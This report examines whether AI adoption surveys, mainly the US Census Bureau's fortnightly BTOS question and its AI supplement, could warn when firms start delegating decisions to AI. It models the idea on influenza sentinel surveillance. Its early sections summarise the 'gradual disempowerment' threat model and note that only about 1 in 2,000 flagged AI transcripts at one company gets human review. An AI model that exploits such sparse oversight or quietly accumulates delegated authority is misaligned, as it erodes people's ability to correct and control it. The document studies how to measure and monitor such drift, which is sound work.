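# AI adoption surveys as early-warning panels for the delegation of decisions to AI

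## What a sentinel panel is, and what counts as delegating a decision to AI

AI adoption surveys measure how many firms or workers use artificial intelligence (AI). Statistical offices and central banks run some of them. AI companies and university researchers also publish their own figures, drawn from questionnaires, payment records or logs of conversations with AI systems. The headline figure is usually an adoption rate, the share of firms or workers that report any use of AI in a stated period.

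Economists mostly use these figures to study productivity and jobs. The figures might also give early warning that companies and public bodies are letting AI systems make decisions that people used to make, but that depends on what the surveys record. A firm that uses AI to tidy up its emails and a firm that lets AI reject loan applications each count as one adopter. Public health agencies have a well-tested method for tracking this kind of shift from a few observation points, and it is a good guide to what a panel of firms would need.

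### Sentinel surveillance

Health agencies track influenza through sentinel surveillance, in which a limited number of clinics and hospitals collect the same data in the same way every week, rather than trying to count every case. In its guide for national authorities, *Global Epidemiological Surveillance Standards for Influenza* (2013), the World Health Organization prefers this to gathering reports from every facility, because it is hard to keep data from very large systems timely and accurate.

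The American network for outpatients is a working example. Each week, about 4,000 healthcare providers report their total number of visits and how many of their patients had an "influenza-like illness", defined as a temperature of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or a sore throat, according to *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, the methods page of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The total is needed because forty feverish patients could mean an epidemic or just a busy clinic. CDC then compares the national percentage with a baseline, which is the average for the quiet weeks of the last three seasons plus two standard deviations (a measure of the usual scatter). The baseline for the 2025–26 season was 3.1%. In the week ending July 11, 2026, the national figure was 0.9%, according to CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026).

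A panel on AI would have to copy five parts of influenza surveillance: selected sites, a fixed case definition, a known denominator, regular reports and a threshold for action. The case definition for influenza is deliberately crude. Many people with a fever and a cough have some other infection, and some people with influenza have no fever. WHO accepts this because the aim is to follow a trend, and it asks laboratories to test a systematic sample of the patients to find out how many have influenza. A survey question about "any use of AI" is crude in the same way, so somebody still has to check a sample of the positive answers to find out how many involve delegating a decision.

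When the 2009 influenza pandemic arrived, most countries had no established surveillance of severe respiratory disease, so they could not compare the outbreak with earlier seasons. An alert rule for firms would also need a baseline, which would have to be collected before delegation to AI starts to rise.

A sentinel panel for AI is a small set of reporting units, chosen because change shows there early, that answer the same questions repeatedly. WHO wants its disease surveillance sites to represent the population. Choosing units for earliness gives more warning but makes the panel less representative, so its rate does not estimate the national one. WHO also warns that its routine system is not a tool for rapidly detecting a new strain, which depends on people reporting odd events immediately. A panel of firms would have the same limitation. It could follow a practice as it spreads, but would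 probably miss the first bank to try it.

### Why the delegation of decisions is worth watching

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed reason for concern. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to care whether those citizens are productive and cooperative. It would have much less reason to care if it lived on taxes from AI profits.

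The argument is that if institutions come to rely less on human labour and thought, people lose the influence they had because they were needed, along with some of their power to steer institutions deliberately. Institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those outcomes more effectively than human staff did. Economic power brings political and cultural influence, so losing one weakens the others. The argument ends with people unable to command resources or affect what happens. No step requires a sudden leap in capability or an AI system that seizes power.

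Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to delegate decisions to AI. They think AI systems will eventually make better and faster choices in areas such as investment and supply chains, and that companies insisting on strict human oversight will then fall behind. Each decision to delegate can be sensible for the manager who makes it. In early 2025, they judged that firms had delegated only a small amount of decision-making, to algorithms for product recommendation, trading and logistics. They proposed tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the scale of unsupervised AI spending.

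This is a chain of conditionals, several of which are open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A single delegated decision also does not amount to a loss of influence. For example, a bank whose software approves card payments still writes the rules and can change them. Delegation can also be good for people when it replaces a poor decision or provides advice to someone who could not afford an expert.

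The case for measurement survives these doubts because it requires only a fair chance that the handover will be hard to reverse and easy to overlook. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that in armed forces, subtle losses of human control might escape notice until people have already ceded authority, and that longitudinal studies, which observe the same subjects over time, might reveal the drift sooner. The worry is no longer a fringe one, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the delegation of key decisions to AI in its definition of one of the risks it asked about. There is less evidence on whether such delegation is happening. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looked for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, found little earlier empirical work to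 build on, and it studied individual users rather than institutions.

### Adoption, use and delegation

Adoption, use and delegation are easy to confuse. Adoption is whether a firm or worker reported any use of AI in the period. Use is a matter of degree, measured for example by the number of tasks that involve AI. Delegation means letting an AI system's output settle a decision or take effect without a person examining that case first. The delegation share is the fraction of a defined class of decisions that firms delegate in this sense.

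Even at AI companies, the use of AI can be far more advanced than the delegation of decisions to it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the handover of AI research into doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions. By November 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Yet decision-making was the least advanced of the three, and senior people still made the consequential choices, such as whether to release a model. An adoption survey would have recorded a "yes" from Anthropic years earlier and could not have detected any change since.

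*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) similarly distinguishes exposure, adoption and delegation. It defines delegation as a change in who owns the task. A radiologist may write reports much faster with AI (high exposure) but still have to read the images and sign. Using two language models' ratings of 18,796 descriptions of work tasks, the paper estimates that AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions with software tools) could take over at least part of 35.2% of task time in world employment in 2026, but could complete only 2.5% without human help. These figures estimate what is technically feasible, so they set an upper limit on delegation but don't measure how much of it happens.

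They found that, across 101 countries, the share of work that people could delegate correlates strongly with observed AI use (r = 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match). But this compares countries at a single time, and shows only that rich countries with many office workers score high on both. To use an ordinary adoption survey as an early warning, we would need to know whether actual delegation inside one country rises in step with use, or lags for years and then jumps.

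### A ladder of five steps

Engineers had to decide how much to hand over to machines long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied how people control remote underwater vehicles at different degrees of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave a general framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. The best-known scale from this literature has ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the human. Few managers could place their firm's decisions on a ten-level scale, but five levels are enough for a questionnaire. An invented insurance claim for a broken phone illustrates the five.

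| Step | What happens to the claim | Is it delegation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI informs | AI summarises the policy and the photographs; a claims handler works out what to do | No, if the handler examines the claim |
| 2. AI recommends and a person decides | AI proposes a payment of £180; the handler accepts or changes it | No, if the handler examines the claim |
| 3. AI acts after approval | AI prepares the payment and sends it once the handler clicks "approve" | No, if the handler examines the claim before clicking |
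| 4. AI acts and a person checks afterwards | AI pays; a handler looks through paid claims the following week | Yes |
| 5. AI acts unchecked | AI pays and nobody looks | Yes |

The condition in the first three rows matters because a person can formally approve the AI's output without examining it. We call this nominal review, and a claim that gets only nominal review counts as delegated. For example, a handler who approves 600 claims in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, so the review may be nominal even though the firm is formally on step 3. Economists describe the same gap as the difference between formal and real authority, a distinction that *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies to AI at work.

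*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) goes further, counting it as delegation when someone adopts an AI system's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with limited independent verification, limited comparison with alternatives, or reduced deliberation. Asking for background information may become delegation if the person accepts the answer as the basis for action. On this view, a decision can be delegated at step 1. For example, a handler who reads only the AI's summary makes the choice in name only if the summary leaves out the clause that would have changed the outcome.

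That seems right as a description of how people lose control of a decision, but it is awkward as a case definition, because "limited" and "reduced" come in degrees and two respondents will draw the line in different places. Whether a person examined the case before the output took effect is closer to a yes-or-no question, though "examined" still needs defining. To examine a case, a person must look at its facts, beyond the AI's conclusion, with enough time and information to reach a different answer. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add incentives and mental engagement to these conditions, which an outsider can hardly observe. They also caution against assuming that people defer, because decades of research on automation found that some users rely on machines too much, while others use them too little or reject them after seeing them make errors. By their account, most existing studies record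 intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe anyone relying on AI in a decision that matters.

Step 4 also covers a wide range, since "checked afterwards" might mean that someone reads every case or almost none. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000. A question about checking afterwards therefore has to cover what share of cases someone checks.

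A firm's place on the ladder can't be inferred from the power of the AI system it has bought. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer) and treats the level as a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent that has to consult its user before each action therefore has much less autonomy than a simple program that runs all night in the background.

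### Splitting the delegation share into three factors

For a fixed class of decisions, such as insurance claims under £500, the delegation share D is a product of three fractions:

D = a × u × f

Here a is the share of all decisions that are made in firms using AI, u is the share of those decisions that involve AI, and f is the share of the AI-involving decisions that take effect unexamined. Multiplying the three gives unexamined AI decisions as a share of all decisions, because each factor's numerator is the next one's denominator. This holds however the factors relate to one another, provided all three refer to the same decisions in the same period.

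An invented example shows why the split is useful. Suppose that in the first year AI-using firms make 20% of the decisions, AI plays a part in 10% of those, and 5% of these take effect unexamined:

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Two years later the three figures are 25%, 12% and 20%:

0.25 × 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.006, or 0.6%

Delegation has risen sixfold while adoption has risen by a quarter. The three growth factors are 1.25, 1.2 and 4, and the largest is for f, which an adoption survey does not measure. An analyst who looked only at adoption and assumed the rest was constant would have estimated the new delegation share at 0.125%.

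Adoption can also rise while delegation falls. Suppose a doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 and u stays at 0.10, but nervous managers tighten their checks, so f falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Delegation then drops from 0.1% to 0.08%, but an alarm tied to adoption would still go off.

Adoption figures are still useful as an upper limit on delegation, because u and f cannot exceed 1 and so D can never exceed a. If firms that use AI make only 5% of the decisions in some class, delegation in that class is at most 5%, even if those firms delegate all of them. This limit is reassuring while adoption is low, but not once nearly every firm has adopted AI. It also means that adoption has to rise before delegation can become widespread, as a leading indicator should. But adoption may rise years earlier, and it levels off as it nears 100%, possibly just when f begins to climb.

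The choice of decision class matters as much as the arithmetic. Email filters have discarded messages without human review for decades, so D for spam filtering is close to 100%, yet nobody feels disempowered by it. If a panel combined spam filtering with hiring and lending, spam decisions would dominate the combined D. A panel needs to measure D separately for a few classes of decision in which errors are seriously harmful or hard to undo.

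### Counting firms, workers or decisions

The factor a is a share of decisions, which ordinary adoption rates don't quite measure. Suppose there are two lenders, one with 900 employees that uses AI and one with 100 that does not. The firm-weighted adoption rate, which counts each firm equally, is 50%. The employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its number of employees, is 90%. If only the smaller lender used AI, the firm-weighted rate would still be 50%, but the employment-weighted rate would be 10%.

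Neither figure has to be close to a. Suppose the larger lender arranges 10,000 complex company loans a year and the smaller one makes 30,000 quick consumer loans. If only the larger firm uses AI, a is 10,000 out of 40,000, or 25%. The same two companies therefore give 50%, 90% or 25%, depending on whether we count firms, employees or decisions. Employment weights are usually the better stand-in for a, because most firms are tiny and a simple count mostly reflects what they do. These weights mislead most where a small staff handles many decisions, which is also where automation is profitable.

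### Five tests for an instrument

Five questions show how much a survey or data series could contribute to a warning.

1. What does it measure? A question about any use of AI bears on a, and then only with suitable weights. Questions about the number of tasks bear on u. Only a question about what happens between the AI's output and its effect bears on f.

2. Who answers, and for what denominator? A company's owner may not know what the staff do with a chatbot, and an employee may not know whether anyone reads the AI's output further down the line. Percentages of firms, workers, conversations and decisions are different quantities. An AI provider's own records contain nothing about the decisions people made without its product, so they cannot yield D by themselves.

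3. How often does it report, and how late? The CDC report on the week ending July 11, 2026 used death records available on July 16. AI can change a workplace quickly enough for such speed to matter: Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure for the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which went from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. That figure concerns who leads the work, not who authorises it, but a survey taken every January would have shown nothing until the climb was over.

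4. Does it cover the places where change comes first? An average over the whole economy dilutes them. If a sector that makes 1% of the decisions goes from delegating none to delegating half, the national figure moves by half a percentage point. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño offer some hints about where to look. In their ratings full delegation peaks for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, and the barriers to it are physical work, legal accountability, the need for personal trust, and lack of access to systems or data. That points towards short, digital tasks that nobody has to sign for.

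5. Is the series stable? A series break is a change of wording or method after which new figures are no longer comparable with earlier ones. In the 2021–22 season CDC removed the phrase "without a known cause other than influenza" from its definition of influenza-like illness, and a higher percentage after that date could come from the shorter definition alone. A survey that adds chatbots to its list of examples of AI can produce the same effect. So can a change in who responds: CDC recalculates its local baselines every week to match the clinics that actually reported.

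## The US Census Bureau's fortnightly question on AI use

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) resembles influenza surveillance more closely than most business surveys do. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends about 200,000 businesses a short questionnaire about sales, staff and prices. Since autumn 2023 it has also asked whether they use AI. The Bureau still labels BTOS an experimental product, but the survey has become the official source people usually cite for how many American firms have adopted AI.

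### How the survey works

Each year the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It divides businesses into strata, which are mostly combinations of sector and state, and samples the same percentage from each. It then splits the sample into six panels with a similar mix of industries and places. The Bureau sends the questionnaire to one panel each fortnight, so each business receives it every 12 weeks, or four or five times in all. After a year the Bureau replaces the whole sample and leaves the old businesses out for at least another year.

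Figures for two successive fortnights come from different businesses, so some of the change between them reflects differences between the two panels. The same businesses are surveyed again after 12 weeks, so 12-week comparisons are less affected by this than two-week ones.

Answering is voluntary. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10% for the 12 weeks from November 2025 to February 2026, when about 117,000 businesses replied, or roughly 20,000 a fortnight.

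The Bureau tries to correct for the missing 90% by giving some respondents more weight, in two steps. It starts with groups defined by state and size. If 1,000 equally weighted small firms in a state received the questionnaire and 80 replied, each reply would count for 12.5 firms. It then repeats the adjustment for groups defined by sector and size, which helps if, say, restaurants reply less often than law firms. Neither step corrects for differences within a group, so if firms that are keen on software are also more likely to fill in an online form, the estimated adoption rate will be too high. The groups are also coarse, with only three size classes. The top class starts at 20 employees, so a builder with 25 staff can represent a company with 25,000 that didn't reply.

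For the margin of error the Bureau uses a method called the jackknife. It puts the responses into ten groups, recalculates the result ten times with a different group left out, and works out the standard error from how much the ten results vary. A rough calculation gives an idea of the size. If 24.6% of a simple random sample of 20,000 firms said yes, the standard error would be

√(0.246 × 0.754 / 20,000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points

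Estimates from two successive fortnights would then have to differ by about 0.7 percentage points to exceed the Bureau's usual 90% margin of error. The real margin is probably wider because the firms' weights are unequal. It also covers only sampling error, not bias from firms that never reply.

### The first wording, and a decline that may not have happened

Until autumn 2025 the question was "In the last two weeks, did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) ... in producing ..." Its examples were "machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents, voice recognition, etc." The question was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

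The economist Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% of businesses answered yes to this wording in September 2023 and about 10% did in late 2025. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the rate rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

That same month, many readers of the survey concluded that AI adoption had begun to fall. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, had charted adoption by firm size in Apollo Academy's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, with each point an average of six surveys. The line for companies with more than 250 employees had turned downwards, and Slok wrote that the data were "starting to show a slowdown in AI adoption for large companies".

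Some press reports drew stronger conclusions from the decline. Wilkins, in *Data Shows That AI Use Is Now Declining at Large Companies*, reported a drop from nearly 14% in mid-June to under 12% in August and saw signs of "a major slowdown". Holmes, in *Census Bureau Says Corporate AI Adoption is Slowing*, reported falling use across American businesses. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* was more careful, calling the decline "small – and perhaps temporary". Fortune (2025) gave 3.7% as the rate for large firms in September 2023, but Tabarrok gives that figure for firms of all sizes.

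A fall of two points among large firms is weak evidence. The Bureau samples the same percentage of businesses from every stratum and does not stratify by size, so large companies are as rare in the sample as they are in the economy. If one respondent in 200 is that large, a six-survey average rests on about 600 replies and, at an adoption rate of 13%, has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Two such averages could easily differ by two points by chance.

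The Bureau replaced its whole sample on July 14, 2025, between the June peak and the August low, so some of the drop may instead reflect differences between the large firms in the old sample and those in the new one. This can't be confirmed or ruled out from the published averages, but an analyst using this series as an early warning would need to mark the replacement dates on the chart.

### The shutdown and the second wording

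A few more survey rounds would have shown whether the decline was continuing, but the federal government shut down from October 1 to November 13, 2025. The Bureau collected no BTOS data between October 6 and November 16, and it did not collect the missing answers later. It lost three rounds, so half of the panels went 24 weeks between questionnaires. Results due on October 9 came out on November 20.

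When collection restarted on November 17, the Bureau had kept the question's opening and examples but changed its ending to "in any of its business functions?" It made the change because of findings from cognitive testing, in which researchers interview people about how they understand a draft question. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation. Some respondents did not see their business as "a producer of goods or services" and thought the question did not apply to them. Others first said no but were in fact using AI for accounting, project management, research or hiring, or through features built into their ordinary software.

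Hiring is the important example because errors in it can do serious harm. Under the first wording, a company could let AI reject job applicants and still answer "no" in good faith. The first series was therefore a poor guide even to whether companies were using AI where delegation would matter most.

The reported rate of AI use jumped from about 10% to 17.3% in six weeks. At the previous year's pace, it would have risen by about half a point, so nearly all of the jump must come from the change in the question's wording. In *Firms using AI*, Poleg therefore keeps the break visible on a public chart and warns against reading the jump as pure growth in adoption.

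Ramp, which publishes a competing index based on business spending, had campaigned for the change and welcomed it. It also reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey had opposed the change because the Bureau could no longer track growth from 2023 onwards. The second question is better, but there are no earlier answers to compare its results with.

### The rise since November 2025

Under the second wording, adoption rose from 17.3% in the fortnight ending November 16, 2025, to 24.6% in the one ending October 4, 2026. It rose faster after April 19, gaining 4.8 points in 24 weeks, compared with 2.5 points in the previous 22. The figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which the data consultancy Kent Applied tabulates each release.

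The path was bumpy, and one of the bumps shows why the panels matter. In early February 2026 the rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in a single fortnight, a bigger drop than the rough margin of error allows for. But the panel behind the 17.5% had last answered in November, when its rate was 17.3%. Measured against itself, it had edged up. Lining up Kent Applied's figures in this way for the sample that served until July 2026 gives six panels with three readings each, and in every panel each reading is higher than the one before:

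| Panel, by its first reading | First | 12 weeks later | 24 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 16 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| November 30 | 17.2% | 18.2% | 20.6% |
| December 14 | 17.8% | 18.9% | 20.6% |
| December 28 | 17.7% | 19.1% | 20.6% |
| January 11 | 18.2% | 19.8% | 21.7% |
| January 25 | 18.9% | 19.8% | 21.5% |

The firms that replied may have differed each time, but this is still much better evidence of a real rise than the change between any two consecutive national figures. A new sample in late July made no visible difference to the national rate, which went from 21.5% to 21.8%.

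Large firms are well ahead. The programmer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, rebuilt Apollo's chart with data up to October 4, 2026, again averaging six surveys:

| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms report slightly more use than those just above them in size, a pattern that Bonney and colleagues call J-shaped. Among the largest firms, use averaged around 30% in February 2026, about ten points higher than eight months earlier. The apparent dip in the summer of 2025 was therefore not the start of a lasting decline. Because the survey question changed in between, it is impossible to tell whether the dip was real but brief or never happened.

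Adoption varies just as widely between sectors. In the collection period ending May 3, 2026, the Census Bureau reported adoption rates of 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. The national rate was 19.8%. Kent Applied put the rate in health care and social assistance at 27.6% for the fortnight ending October 4.

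AI use in the information and finance sectors had not changed significantly since December, although the national rate was rising. Use in these sectors may have paused, or it may have grown at the national pace and the sector samples were too small to show it. This is a drawback for an early-warning panel, which should measure these sectors most precisely.

BTOS also includes a question on whether the business expects to use AI during the next six months, which could serve as a leading indicator if firms can predict their own behaviour. According to TechInformed's summary, *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (2026), a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared the predictions with what firms reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. Their predictions were closer by the fourth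 quarter of 2025, when just over 20% expected to use AI and just over 21% reported doing so in the second quarter of 2026. Answers collected for Bonney and colleagues' study pointed to about 22% by fall 2026, which turned out slightly too low. The question now gives a fair forecast of adoption a few months ahead, but not of what firms will let the AI do.

### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The Census Bureau had to comply, and from October 19 its questionnaire asked about the use of "Super Intelligence or SI", with a bracketed note giving Artificial Intelligence and AI as the former names. The question still covered every business function.

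The list of examples had also grown since November 2025, and it replaced bare technical terms such as "machine learning" with "SI-powered data analysis", "virtual SI agents for customer service", and SI for forecasting, pricing, coding and quality control. Willison, who found the new text while updating the chart, called it absurd but noted that the questionnaire at least spelled out the old name.

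The share saying yes barely moved, from 24.6% in the last fortnight under the old name to 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two under the new one, the second of which ended on November 1. The two panels surveyed under the new name had answered the AI question 12 weeks earlier, with rates of 21.8% and 22.4%, so they rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points. Those gains are reassuringly close to the 1.5 to 2.4 points that the six panels in the earlier sample gained over their last 12 weeks.

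Health care's rate dropped from 27.6% to 24.6% when the name changed, but the change may not have caused the drop. The rate had also fallen three points in a fortnight in February, when the wording stayed the same.

The share of firms that were unsure seems to have changed more. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses were answering "do not know" by early December. It says the share has risen since the renaming, but that nobody has established a link between the two. An unfamiliar term could plausibly confuse people, but the spread of AI features inside ordinary software could also have made the question harder to answer, whatever term it used. A longer list of examples might prompt more firms to answer yes. These effects could partly cancel out, so a steady rate of yes answers does not prove that the rewording did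 not distort the results.

If about 25% of firms say they use AI and 13.9% say they don't know, the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 39%, even if every other answer is correct. A firm that doesn't know whether its software contains AI is also unlikely to know whether anyone examines the software's decisions.

### BTOS against the five tests

The survey's best feature is its speed. Figures for the fortnight that ended on October 4, 2026, came out 18 days later, on October 22. A change that took six months, like the surge in Claude-led research at Anthropic, would span about 13 national readings. The survey's main flaw is the gap left by the 2025 shutdown, which is serious for an early-warning system because a political dispute unrelated to AI stopped data collection for six weeks.

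BTOS coverage is broad, but the survey excludes public administration, and with it the agencies that decide on taxes, benefits, visas and policing. It therefore provides no information on states, one of the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. It also omits the central bank and a category of funds, trusts and other financial vehicles, along with farms, railways, the Postal Service, religious organisations, private households and businesses without employees.

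The sector figures also leave out companies that operate in several sectors, which the Bureau counts only in the national total. An insurer that also owns a software business therefore appears in neither the finance rate nor the information rate. Diversified companies tend to be large, and large companies use AI the most, so the sector rates may miss some of the heaviest users. State figures likewise leave out companies that operate in more than one state.

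A sentinel panel also has to observe the same units repeatedly, but BTOS follows each firm for only a year. In the previous section's invented example, the share of decisions involving AI that nobody examined rose from 5% to 20% over two years. None of the firms sampled at the start would still have been in the sample at the end. The Bureau could see that the new firms differed from the old ones, but not that any particular firm had relaxed its checks.

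In its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) questionnaire, the Census Bureau asks each business for a single reply covering "all locations, subsidiaries, and divisions", and it encourages estimates. In a business with four employees, the owner probably knows the answer. In a bank with 50,000, the person who opens the email may know about the official chatbot licence but not about a scoring model in the loans department. The national adoption rate of 24.6% is a share of businesses, so the bank counts for about as much as a dental practice. The rate is not an estimate of *a*, the share of decisions made in firms that use AI, nor is it a safe upper limit on delegation. Among firms with at least 250 employees the rate is 40.7%, and those firms may make a large share of the decisions in lending, insurance or hiring.

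The question's stability is poor. It has had three wordings in about three years, and the first change came right after a gap in the data. More changes may follow, because in September 2026 the Bureau proposed adding further AI questions to the regular questionnaire, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). An alert rule would have an unbroken baseline of only 24 readings, from November 2025 to October 2026, and the adoption rate was rising for most of that time. CDC can base its influenza threshold on weeks with little flu activity, but US AI adoption has had no comparable quiet period recently.

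The question's most serious limitation is that its only possible answers, yes, no and "do not know", cannot place a firm on the ladder of five steps. A note to the 2025 questionnaire defines AI as systems able to perform tasks that normally need human intelligence, "such as decision-making", and lists "decision making systems" among its types. A lender whose software refuses loans on its own should therefore answer yes, but so should a firm that uses AI for other tasks covered by the definition. A separate supplement, which the Bureau has run twice, asks more about what firms do with AI.

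If five insurers each started on a different step, and the first four moved to the fifth step over the following year, all five would answer yes both times and the adoption rate would not change.

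## The Census Bureau's supplement on functions, tasks and jobs

The Census Bureau has twice attached a longer set of AI questions to BTOS, first from December 2023 to February 2024 and again from November 17, 2025, to February 8, 2026. The supplements covered what the AI did, whether it took over tasks from employees and whether it changed the number of jobs. Some of those answers might help distinguish the five insurers that all said yes to the core question of whether they used AI.

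The later supplement ran for 12 weeks, just long enough to reach each of the six BTOS panels once, so the results describe a single winter and cannot show whether any firm moved up the ladder. The Bureau expected the longer questionnaire to take 20 minutes, compared with about nine for the ordinary one, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The results came out on May 7, 2026, 88 days after collection ended.

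### What changed after the first supplement

In 2023–24 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, a narrow wording that later caused problems in the core question. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) found that firms using AI often had it do the work of employees or of existing software. About a fifth said AI had replaced existing equipment or software, but only 2.6% said it had reduced their employment, while 2.8% reported an increase and 94.6% saw no change.

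The first supplement also listed AI technologies, including "decision making systems based on AI". That option would have identified firms that had such a system, though not whether anyone examined its decisions. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) explains that two new questions, one on AI techniques and one on business functions, would replace the list to make the concepts clearer. The published questionnaire has the question on functions but none on techniques, so the supplement no longer includes the option closest to delegation.

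The U.S. Census Bureau tested the new questions in interviews before using them. Its *Generic Information Collection Request* allowed for at most 30 interviews in two rounds and gave priority to companies that had already reported using AI. Thirty interviews can reveal confusing wording, but they are too few to show how often firms misreport.

### The questions, and who received them

The supplement's main questions all covered the previous six months, while the core question covers two weeks. Quotations below come from the Census Bureau questionnaire.

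| Question | Possible answers | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the business use AI "in any of the following business functions?" | Yes, no or don't know, for each of 15 functions | All firms |
| Did it use AI to "perform a task previously done by an employee", to "supplement or enhance" an employee's task, or to "introduce a new task"? | Any that apply, or none | Firms using AI in a function |
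| "How many tasks previously done by employees were instead performed by" AI? | A small, moderate or large number | Firms that ticked "perform" in the question above |
| Did AI "perform operations previously performed by existing software or equipment?" | Yes, no or don't know | Firms using AI in a function |
| How did AI "affect this business's total employment?" | Increased, decreased or did not change | Firms using AI in a function |
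| Did employees use AI "to assist in any work-related tasks that support business functions?" | Yes, no or don't know | All firms |
| Did employees use generative AI "to assist in any work-related tasks?" | Yes, no or don't know | All firms |

The 15 functions cover most of what a company does: making goods, providing services, sales and marketing, public relations, customer service, distribution, purchasing and supply chains, quality control, information technology (IT), research and development, human resources, finance and accounting, strategy and business development, legal and compliance, and management and administration.

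Firms whose employees used generative AI ticked the kinds of work it helped with. The list included writing, coding, customer support and data analysis, but not approving, refusing, selecting or pricing. The question also used the verb "assist", which implies that a person stays in charge, so a firm whose employees let a chatbot choose which applicants to interview had no obvious box to tick.

A firm that reported no AI use in any function skipped the questions about tasks and jobs, even if its employees used AI every day.

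### What firms reported

Bonney and colleagues (2026) report that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function during the supplement. Weighted by employment, the rate was 32%, but this counts all employees of those firms, whether or not they used AI themselves. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI, or 60% to 70% when weighted by employment.

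Most firms that used AI (57%) used it in three or fewer functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52% of AI users, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%. Distribution, production and purchasing were among the least common.

These figures give a tighter upper limit on delegation than the core question can, because a firm that uses no AI in human resources cannot have delegated hiring decisions to it. Human resources, finance and legal compliance all rank below IT, so at most 41% of AI users, or about 7% of all firms (0.41 × 0.18), have AI in any one of them. The limit is rough because it counts every firm equally, and the largest employers use AI much more. It also assumes that the respondent knew what each department was doing.

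That assumption looks doubtful, because employees used AI for work in 23% of firms (41% when weighted by employment), while only 18% of firms used it in a function. Part of the gap may come from the periods covered, since the question about employees covered six months and the 18% is in line with the core question's fortnightly readings. But Bonney and colleagues also find that use spreads in both directions, with some workers using AI where the firm has not formally adopted it and some firms adopting AI that their workers do not use for tasks.

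Bonney and colleagues report that the most common use of generative AI was writing or editing, in 85% of the firms whose workers used it. Searching for information or technical help came next at 50%, then document analysis at 47%. In 65% of firms, workers used generative AI for no more than three kinds of task.

As for the effect on employees' tasks, 66% of AI users said that AI only supplemented or enhanced them. The share rises to 91% if we include firms where AI did this and also replaced tasks or introduced new ones. At most 34% of AI users can therefore have replaced any employee's task, and of those that did, 71% replaced only a small number. Combining the two figures gives an upper limit for firms where AI replaced a moderate or large number of tasks:

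0.34 × 0.29 ≈ 0.10, or 10% of AI users

That is less than 2% of all firms. Taken at face value, this figure means AI had replaced much of employees' work in very few American businesses by early 2026.

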